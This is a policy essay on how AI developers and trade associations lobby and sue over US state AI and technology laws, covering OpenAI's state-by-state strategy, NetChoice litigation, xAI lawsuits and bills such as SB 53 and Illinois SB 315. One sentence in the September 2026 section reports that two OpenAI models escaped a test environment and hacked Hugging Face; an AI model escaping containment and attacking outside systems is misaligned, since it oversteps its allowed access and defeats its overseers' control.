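OpenAI has a public strategy for spreading AI laws from state to state, which it calls "reverse federalism". As its chief global affairs officer explained in July 2026, states pass laws that mirror one another, which creates a national standard in practice, and Congress can then adopt something similar (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). According to Gizmodo, Politico had earlier reported that OpenAI was lobbying state by state to carry out this plan.

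OpenAI wants states to copy the main elements of safety laws in California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Unlike Amazon in Virginia, OpenAI is promoting, in its own name, rules that legislators have already passed. It is lobbying directly rather than through a trade association.

The strategy may get safeguards into law while Congress is stalled, and similar state laws would be easier for OpenAI to follow. It could also limit how strict the laws become. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and argues that states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. If states accept the existing laws as the standard, a legislator who proposes a stricter one has to justify the difference.

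But OpenAI's standard has already become stricter. Illinois took elements of the California and New York laws and added an independent audit, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). OpenAI now counts audits among the essentials. In September it backed further California bills, including one on AI-driven biological threats, according to Forkast. So OpenAI accepts some additions to the first version, although it may still be choosing which ones spread.

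Anthropic also supported the California and New York laws, but it wants later states to go further. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. In June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

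Anthropic says it takes this position because AI capabilities are advancing quickly. As with the chip bills, the position could also help it commercially. Different state laws would burden Anthropic too, which makes its position more believable, though a large developer can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up.

### Whether a company's name on the template matters

An association's template can be more open than a company's. Amazon's role in drafting Virginia's bill was hidden, while CCIA has publicly promoted Nebraska's law as a template for other states in an article on its policy site, Wham's *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (2026). ALEC also publishes its models, but legislators who copy them don't credit ALEC in their bills.

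A model bill that a company publishes under its own name spreads in much the same way as one from a trade association. The main difference is that people can tell which company is proposing it. If OpenAI recommends a law, legislators can ask how OpenAI would benefit, and its customers and staff can object.

A company can put its name on a model bill without revealing everything it wants. OpenAI, for example, could publicly endorse an audit requirement while its lobbyists privately ask legislators to narrow the definition of an audit. A part-time legislator with one aide may not have time to spot the change.

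## Lawsuits brought by associations against state technology laws

Companies that oppose a state technology law can ask a court to block it after it passes, and often their trade association sues for them. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, does so regularly. In mid-November 2026, the case list accompanying *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) on its website had 27 entries, 26 against states and one against Chicago.

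### Suing on members' behalf

People and companies normally have to sue over their own injuries. Associational standing, the right of an association to sue on behalf of its members, is an exception. The test comes from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), in which a body that promoted Washington's apples challenged a North Carolina rule on labelling apple crates. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, set out its three parts in an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An association must show that:

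- its members could have sued on their own
- the interest it wants to protect is relevant to its purpose
- neither its claim nor the remedy it wants requires individual proof from members

The first part is a constitutional requirement. The third is "prudential", meaning that courts adopted it for practical reasons. Trade associations can usually meet the first two parts easily, but the third is harder to meet when members' products differ.

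Standing to sue on its members' behalf became a problem for NetChoice in a case about California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, a 2024 law that stops platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In its *Plaintiff's Supplemental Brief Regarding Associational Standing* (2024), NetChoice argued that its members did not need to be parties to the case for a court to decide whether the state may regulate access to protected speech.

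The Ninth Circuit disagreed about the feeds in September 2025. A feed is probably speech under the First Amendment if it carries out a company's editorial choices, but probably not if it only responds to what users click on. A court would therefore have to examine each member's algorithm. NetChoice has dozens of members, but it named only six platforms that it thought the law covered and described how only three of them worked (YouTube, Facebook and Instagram).

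The same ruling let NetChoice challenge, on its members' behalf, another part of the law that requires like counts to be hidden from minors by default. The court found that this rule was probably unconstitutional. An association can therefore have standing to challenge some parts of a law but not others.

In a 2024 Supreme Court case about the abortion drug mifepristone, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing alone, doubted that the Constitution lets an association sue over injuries that only its members have suffered. If a majority of the Court agreed, companies would have to bring these cases in their own names.

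### What members gain and give up

An association can spread the cost of one lawsuit across many companies. After NetChoice lost its challenge to a California law's provisions on personalised feeds, Meta, TikTok and Google each challenged the same law separately on 13 November 2025. They filed three complaints through three law firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025).

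The companies' names were now on the cases, and the state attorney general's office replied that they had used addictive features to target children for profit. The office could have said the same about NetChoice's members, but the blame would have been shared among them.

By letting its association sue, a company also avoids some discovery, the process in which the parties to a lawsuit demand documents and written answers from each other. The state can still subpoena a member that isn't a party, but the court has to protect that member from undue burden. Limiting discovery matters to a social media company whose internal research on teenagers could help other people sue it. Members may also fear retaliation if they sue in their own names, since the attorney general defending the law may be investigating them over something else, though it's hard to tell how often this affects their decisions.

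An association can't hide its members completely if it wants to win. Companies lose deniability as they supply more evidence for its case. People from Meta and YouTube gave sworn declarations in the California feeds case, and their names appear in the list of documents on EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)*. The Ninth Circuit also repeated a remark by Justice Samuel Alito that it was "a mystery" how NetChoice expected to succeed without disclosing which platforms it thought a law reached.

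In return for this partial cover, members let the association decide which arguments to make and whether to settle. A company with good evidence about its own product may see the association lose on a broader argument, and it can't settle the association's case on terms that suit only itself. It can still sue separately, as Meta and Google did, but by then it may face an unfavorable precedent.

### Facial challenges after *Moody*

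The broader argument is usually a facial challenge, in which the plaintiff claims that a law is invalid and that the state therefore can't enforce it against anyone. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff claims only that the state can't constitutionally enforce the law against particular companies.

If NetChoice wins an as-applied challenge, the ruling protects its members, which makes it something like a selective benefit. A successful facial challenge also protects companies that never paid dues, so it is a collective good.

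To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Suppose a law requires age checks at 200 online services and unlawfully restricts speech at 20 of them, all social networks. Any of the 20 could win an as-applied challenge with evidence about its own service. An association bringing a facial challenge would also need to show what the law does to the other 180, which might include shops and taxi apps. If the law is valid for most of those, the facial challenge will probably fail, although courts weigh the applications rather than simply count them.

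In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required a facial challenge to address the full range of a law's applications. NetChoice and CCIA had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate content. The Court agreed that platforms' editorial choices are protected speech, but it sent the cases back because the argument had focused on the largest platforms' best-known services and neglected others such as Gmail, Etsy and Uber. The Court presented this requirement as existing law, although it had often allowed facial challenges without such thorough proof, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

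The comment criticises the Ninth Circuit for applying *Moody* unevenly. The court blocked the rule on like counts for every company without asking what other kinds of feedback the rule covered, but required a detailed record on personalised feeds. This inconsistency could encourage legislators to write vaguer laws. If California had restricted "feedback" without mentioning likes, NetChoice might have needed far more evidence to block the rule.

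### California's Age-Appropriate Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to online services that children are likely to use and regulates how those services handle children's data, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child for an intentional violation. NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and a district judge blocked all of it in 2023.

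After *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit overturned most of that order in 2024 but kept the block on a requirement to assess and reduce risks to children. The district judge then blocked the entire law again. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned most of the second order too. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained which parts of the law could take effect while the case continued.

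| Part of the law | Status after the March 2026 ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on risks to children | Still blocked by the 2024 ruling | Raises the same free-speech problem for every covered business |
| Limits on using children's data | Blocked | Too vague |
| Restriction on "dark patterns", or manipulative designs | Blocked | Too vague |
| Estimating users' ages | No longer blocked | Too little evidence for a facial challenge |
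| The law as a whole | No longer blocked | NetChoice hadn't shown how the law affects the full range of businesses it covers |

NetChoice argued that the whole law regulated speech because a company had to look at its service's content to find out whether children were likely to use it. But the law lists six indicators, any one of which is enough, and some depend only on how many children use the service. California pointed out that children might use Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo, and NetChoice didn't directly address these examples.

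Smith suggested that NetChoice could have brought an as-applied challenge for some of its members. NetChoice had given its as-applied claims one sentence in its motion. But Nelson's ruling six months earlier makes as-applied challenges difficult too when members' products work differently. An association now needs evidence about the whole industry for a facial challenge, and may need its members to join the case for an as-applied one.

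Both sides welcomed the March ruling. NetChoice called it "a major victory" that left the law "hanging on by a thread", MLex reported, while Common Sense Media called it a huge win for California's children. EPIC counted it as the Ninth Circuit's third rebuke of NetChoice's tactics. Parts of the ruling support each description, which is one reason a simple count of NetChoice's wins would mean little. NetChoice's litigation page features victories and new lawsuits but no defeats, so a success rate based on it would also be unreliable.

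### Cases in other states

NetChoice has done better in several district courts. In March 2025 it won a permanent block on Arkansas's Act 689, an age-verification law. That December it won a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues, against the state's Act 901. A court later blocked Act 900 too, which NetChoice had called a "cosmetic" update of Act 689.

Virginia passed a law that by default limits users under 16 to one hour of social media a day. NetChoice sued in November 2025, and a federal judge blocked the law on 27 February 2026. According to Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, the judge accepted that the state meant to protect children but found that the law burdened much more speech than necessary, including adults' speech.

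NetChoice suffered a setback in August 2025, when the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law while the association's challenge continued. Bluesky and Nextdoor soon announced that they would block internet addresses in Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Nextdoor is a NetChoice member, and its decision shows that members still have to decide for themselves how to comply while an association's lawsuit continues.

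Several newer cases concern health warnings on social media. In 2025, a judge blocked Colorado's requirement to show them to minors, and the state has appealed. NetChoice cited that decision when it sued Minnesota on 29 April 2026, arguing that a state can't force companies to deliver its message. It made a similar argument when it sued New York on 13 November, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed that autumn against California's warning law.

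Later in November NetChoice challenged Vermont's own design code, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027. NetChoice argues that to work out users' ages, websites would have to collect sensitive information from adults as well as children (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*).

### States and civil-liberties groups

EPIC argues that technology companies use facial challenges to stop laws before anyone can see how they work. In its view, NetChoice compares feeds to newspapers without explaining how its members' algorithms select posts. A feed that monitors users and shows them whatever keeps them on the site longest may not express the company's views at all. New York led 23 other states and the District of Columbia in a brief supporting California's law on feeds. The states included Texas, Idaho and Utah, so both Democratic-led and Republican-led states opposed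 NetChoice's lawsuit.

Other civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the libertarian Cato Institute, sided with NetChoice in that case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation doesn't always side with the industry, and had criticised the Virginia privacy law that Amazon wrote. Its support suggests that these lawsuits raise real questions about free speech even when they protect companies' advertising revenue.

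States can also respond to a lawsuit by writing a better law. A company or association that sues early may stop an unconstitutional rule before it does harm, but the court then has to guess how the state would enforce it. In the feeds case, the Ninth Circuit refused to rule on California's age checks because the attorney general hadn't yet decided what they would involve.

### Who has sued over state AI laws

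None of the titles on NetChoice's list mentions AI chatbots, training data or frontier safety, although some give only an official's name and a state. The prominent challenges to state AI laws have instead come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with help from the Justice Department.

In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer may have to describe its data in some detail to prove that they are a trade secret, so confidentiality is a reason to sue alone, just as it led large firms to lobby the Federal Communications Commission alone.

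But suing on its own didn't give xAI a stronger case. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Judges have made much the same criticism of NetChoice. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled as of July. Anthropic and OpenAI were by then working to comply with the law, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

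Some free-speech advocates favor such disclosure. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports AI transparency laws on the grounds that a few large companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

xAI got further in Colorado. In April 2026 it challenged a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. NetChoice applauded the lawsuit but left xAI to bring it. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

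The company, the department and the state soon agreed to suspend the case's deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement. xAI could negotiate the pause without consulting other members of an association. Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a version that dropped many of the provisions xAI had challenged, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains. The new version takes effect in January 2027. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had already supported federal limits on state AI regulation.

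xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. The Justice Department supported it there as well, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Few positions would seem better suited to an association's cover, yet xAI took this one in its own name. Either it couldn't find an association willing to sue or it cared less about blame than about controlling the case.

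The federal government can bring some of the lawsuits that an association would otherwise bring. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memo from the attorney general, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If the task force wins, developers benefit without paying for the lawsuit or appearing in it. But they have even less control over the lawsuit than an association's members would, and the Justice Department may choose arguments they would rather avoid. For example, a developer with many customers who care about discrimination might not want the public to connect it with the Colorado case.

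### Why no association seems to have challenged a frontier safety law

As of late November 2026, no association appears to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety. Disagreement among members may be one reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported both laws, so an association that included either company would be challenging a law that a member had endorsed. This doesn't explain why NetChoice has apparently not sued, because neither company is among its recorded members.

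The *Moody* decision isn't an obvious obstacle either, because a law that covers only a few large developers has fewer applications to examine than one that covers most of the internet. That should make a facial challenge easier to prepare. But to establish standing, NetChoice would have to show that the law harmed at least one of its members, and with so few developers covered, most people would guess that the member was Google or Meta.

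The developers may also find these laws acceptable, perhaps because they consider the rules sensible, or because a large company can comply cheaply while a public fight against a safety law would upset its staff and customers. Google, Meta and Microsoft might instead be waiting for Congress or the Justice Department to remove the laws, so the lack of a lawsuit doesn't show that the companies support the laws. One of them might decide to sue if a state tried to fine it, since it would then have a specific injury to sue over and less anonymity to protect.

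## What AI developers and their associations said about the same bills

In June 2026, NetChoice asked the governor of Illinois to veto SB 315, a bill that required annual audits of the largest AI developers (NetChoice, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among NetChoice's recorded members, both supported the bill. Google and Meta are recorded members, but neither seems to have taken a public position on the bill.

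When an association opposes a bill that a developer supports or won't discuss, the developer may be avoiding blame, the members may disagree, or the largest members may control the association. The developer may also have changed its position so recently that the association hasn't yet updated its own.

The table gives public positions on the main state bills. CTA stands for the Consumer Technology Association and SIIA for the Software & Information Industry Association. A developer missing from a row may have had no view, lobbied privately, or taken a position that drew little attention.

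| Bill | Main provisions | Developers | Associations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Audits, shutdown capability and liability for the largest models | OpenAI against; Anthropic had mixed feelings | CTA, SIIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, and the California and US Chambers of Commerce against | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic for; OpenAI lobbied against it but later supported it | CTA, BSA and Chamber of Progress against; CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber against unless amended | Signed |
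| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic for | CTA critical | Signed, without audits |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Protection from liability for catastrophes | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | None found | No record of passage |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | Safety plans, and liability for harm to children | Anthropic for | None found | No record of passage |
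| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Safety frameworks and annual audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for | NetChoice, CCIA, CTA and Chamber of Progress against; TechNet objected to the audits | Signed |
| Massachusetts bill (2026) | Independent evaluation every four months | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against | None found | In conference committee in early September |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Standards and a registry for AI auditors | OpenAI for | BSA and TechNet against both; CCIA and the California Chamber against AB 1405 | Both signed |

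### SB 1047: open opposition

SB 1047 would have regulated the developers of the largest AI models. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that promoting AI safety was critical, but objected that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability regardless of fault. SIIA and CTA (2024) warned that developers might take their business elsewhere. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work.

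OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in its own name, telling the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it supported federal regulation. It had little need to act through an association, since former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress had already criticised the bill (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

Anthropic was less hostile. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company saw a good idea in the bill but worried that its precise tests would soon be out of date. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he thought it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

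### SB 53: Anthropic's endorsement and the associations' objections

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mostly on disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

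Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. The company suggested several ways to strengthen the bill but did not propose restoring the audits.

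On 12 August, CTA (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 53, mainly because of the audits. In September, after legislators had removed the audits, the committee still listed CTA, BSA, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. CTA might have stayed opposed anyway, because it also thought that regulating AI models should be left to the federal government.

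The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet jointly asked for amendments. They complained, among other things, that the bill exempted smaller developers, which could also build dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. This complaint is surprising from associations with many small members. It would have suited large developers that wanted their smaller rivals to follow the same rules, so it could be a sign that the largest members control the associations. But Governor Newsom's expert group had made the same argument, and the associations may have chosen it because they expected it to persuade him.

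Anthropic was the only frontier AI developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. OpenAI wasn't listed, although it had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). So the absence of Google, Meta and Microsoft doesn't show that they were neutral.

In a public letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. The letter was more cautious than outright opposition and never mentioned SB 53. The final bill partly met OpenAI's request by letting the state accept compliance with federal rules that were at least as strict.

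A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI had supported. OpenAI may have started supporting it after it passed, but the post doesn't mention the earlier lobbying.

Google had ties to TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress, which all objected to SB 53, but Google itself took no public position. Its silence could reflect blame avoidance or indifference, since Anthropic's endorsement listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the developers that already had similar safety practices. Meta's silence is just as hard to interpret.

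### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a safety framework, but it gave them only 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. CTA complained to Newsom that the New York bill would threaten open-source models and require "problematic 3rd party audits".

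The RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The report doesn't identify the companies or associations responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported the act, but their support doesn't show whether either wanted the audits removed.

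Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after it passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

NetChoice argued that the necessary auditing standards and certifying bodies "simply do not exist". CCIA (2026) also asked for a veto because of the audits. CTA wrote that there were too few qualified auditors and advised Illinois to wait for the results of the California and New York laws. CTA had criticised both laws before the governors signed them.

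TechNet, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both joined, objected to one part of the bill, whereas NetChoice and CCIA, whose recorded members include neither company, asked the governor to reject all of it. TechNet's representative told a legislative committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

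The difference is roughly consistent with disagreement among members softening an association's position. A strict veto would have kept TechNet from criticising the audits at all. However, its announcements that the two companies had joined are undated, and TechNet may have said more in private than in committee.

Only a few of NetChoice's dozens of members are likely to train models large enough for SB 315 to cover. Perhaps Google or Meta wanted the veto letter and the others didn't care, or perhaps the others worry that audits will spread. CTA, for example, also opposed audits in a California bill on AI in healthcare, partly because hospitals would have to pay for them. An association could therefore oppose SB 315 for the sake of members the bill didn't affect.

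OpenAI and Anthropic had to accept only a limited audit requirement in Illinois. Auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework but don't assess the framework's quality, so a developer with a vague framework may pass easily.

### The Illinois liability bills

Earlier that spring, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported different bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability when a model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have covered cases in which AI helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

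Anthropic called the bill's approach a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, called it "pretty indefensible". OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

OpenAI took this unpopular position in its own name, so companies don't always leave such positions to their associations. It may have expected little public attention, been unable to find an association willing to make the case, or thought the position was reasonable and not worth hiding.

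Anthropic opposed SB 3444 even though the bill would have given it the same protection, which could have saved it a great deal of money. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic had little to lose by opposing it.

Anthropic's preferred bill, SB 3261, required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and to report incidents. It also made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That provision might have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, since families were already suing OpenAI over harms linked to ChatGPT. Either concern for children or commercial advantage would have led Anthropic to support the bill.

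The frontier safety law that Illinois passed that year was SB 315, which both companies could accept.

### Massachusetts: more frequent evaluations

The Massachusetts senate passed an economic development bill that would require AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models posed catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarises a report by The Information.

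OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to consider annual audits like those in Illinois. In a September post, it said that it supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI wanted some audits but not the ones in the bill. Someone who read only the September post could easily conclude that OpenAI supported the bill's approach.

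OpenAI used a law it supported in one state to argue against a stricter one in another. It may really have been worried about inconsistent rules, since it warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result". Either way, its support for SB 315 in Illinois didn't mean it would welcome tougher rules elsewhere.

Google's opposition to the Massachusetts provisions is the clearest record of its view of outside scrutiny. That opposition makes it somewhat more likely that Google agreed with what NetChoice and CCIA had told Illinois. But OpenAI also opposed the provisions after supporting annual audits, so Google could have supported annual audits too.

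### Federal bills to block state laws

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and rejected it after governors, attorneys general and state legislators objected. A later attempt to preempt state AI laws through a defence bill also failed.

Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the ban, according to two people cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The lobbying angered White House officials. Albergotti thought it probably wouldn't change much in Washington but could help Anthropic recruit researchers and improve its position under the next president.

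In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal safety rules. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and a federally licensed auditor would check their compliance twice a year.

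Developers and associations sound most alike on federal rules, which CTA, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they would prefer to a patchwork of state ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic have supported some state laws while Congress remains stalled, whereas CTA has used the case for federal rules as a reason to reject state bills.

Members of an association can easily agree to leave regulation to Congress, because the position is acceptable both to those that want a strict federal law and to those that expect Congress to do nothing. The associations could therefore write their letters on SB 1047 and SB 315 without settling how strict the federal law should be.

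A federal bill with real requirements would make that disagreement harder to avoid. For instance, if TechNet supported preemption but opposed the licensed auditors, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to decide whether to object publicly.

### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 Nvidia published a letter asking policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some Trump administration officials had reportedly been trying to limit the use of these models. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and more than a dozen other technology companies backed the letter, along with non-profit industry groups such as the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that it also signed.

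The letter argued that open models lower costs, increase competition and let outside researchers look for security flaws. It acknowledged that the use of open models is difficult to track, which can make cybercrime harder to stop.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have signed the letter in its own name. It had a safety reason not to, because a developer can't easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It also had a commercial reason, because it sells access to closed models and might well have wanted stronger measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A White House official had said that a Chinese company trained its open model Kimi K3 this way, using outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. The letter recommended targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying and warned against sweeping restrictions on such techniques.

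The signatories also had commercial reasons. Meta and IBM have released open models, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that run them. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, so its signature is harder to explain by product sales alone. In its September post, OpenAI argues that most open models compete on cost and control and that safety rules should focus on the most capable systems.

SiliconANGLE doesn't mention Google either, so the letter can't settle where Google stood.

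Blame avoidance doesn't explain why the others signed the letter. Most of its arguments were about competition and access, which many customers and software developers would like, and companies have good reason to put their names to positions they expect credit for.

### The calls for regulation in September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both began asking for stricter rules in 2026. In 2024 Anthropic expected third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but thought governments and developers should experiment with it first. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

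In August OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had already started paying for similar safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Whether OpenAI supported the law for safety or to gain an advantage, the law would make its competitors bear the same costs.

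On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said developers might need to slow down or stop. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were seeking more government oversight. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft was also raising alarms about AI safety.

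President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and Congress was not moving quickly to impose limits, so a developer could ask for strict federal rules without much risk of getting them soon. Its position on a state bill that might pass is better evidence of what regulation it supports.

Newsom signed two such bills on the day of OpenAI's announcement. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed them because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

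OpenAI said it hadn't previously endorsed some of the California bills but had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. This is the strongest evidence in the record that a company had changed its view and an association had not yet adopted the new one. OpenAI announced its support only after the legislature had passed the bills, so the endorsement didn't help them pass, and BSA had little time to respond. If BSA still opposes state audit rules in 2027, delay will be a less convincing explanation for the difference between their positions.

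Microsoft's position is harder to establish because it doesn't seem to have commented publicly on either bill. It was warning about AI safety in the same month that BSA opposed both, but it might still have agreed with BSA that audit standards should be national, since the two views are compatible.

In a letter against AB 1405, TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber and another group complained that AI auditors had no comprehensive standards to follow. SB 813 would create a commission to develop such standards, yet TechNet later opposed it in July. TechNet argued that California's standards could conflict with those of other states, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

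An association that wants one national standard can make all these arguments honestly. A critic could point out that the same arguments would defeat almost any state audit law, because the association can call a law premature if standards don't exist and say it adds to the patchwork if the state tries to write them.

In June, Anthropic called for licensing and publishing standards for independent evaluators, which is close to the aim of SB 813. Yet the committee's July lists don't include Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while TechNet appears among its opponents. Anthropic may have preferred a federal system or found SB 813 too weak, since following the bill's standards was voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft weren't on the July lists either.

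BSA's opposition to the two bills contrasts most clearly with the developers' September calls. That season, ITI also lobbied against chip bills that Anthropic supported, and NetChoice sued over social media warnings, but these disputes concerned different policies. Most of the association letters on frontier safety date from before September, so they can't show how the associations responded to the developers' new positions.

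### Companies that use AI ask for a say

On 19 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

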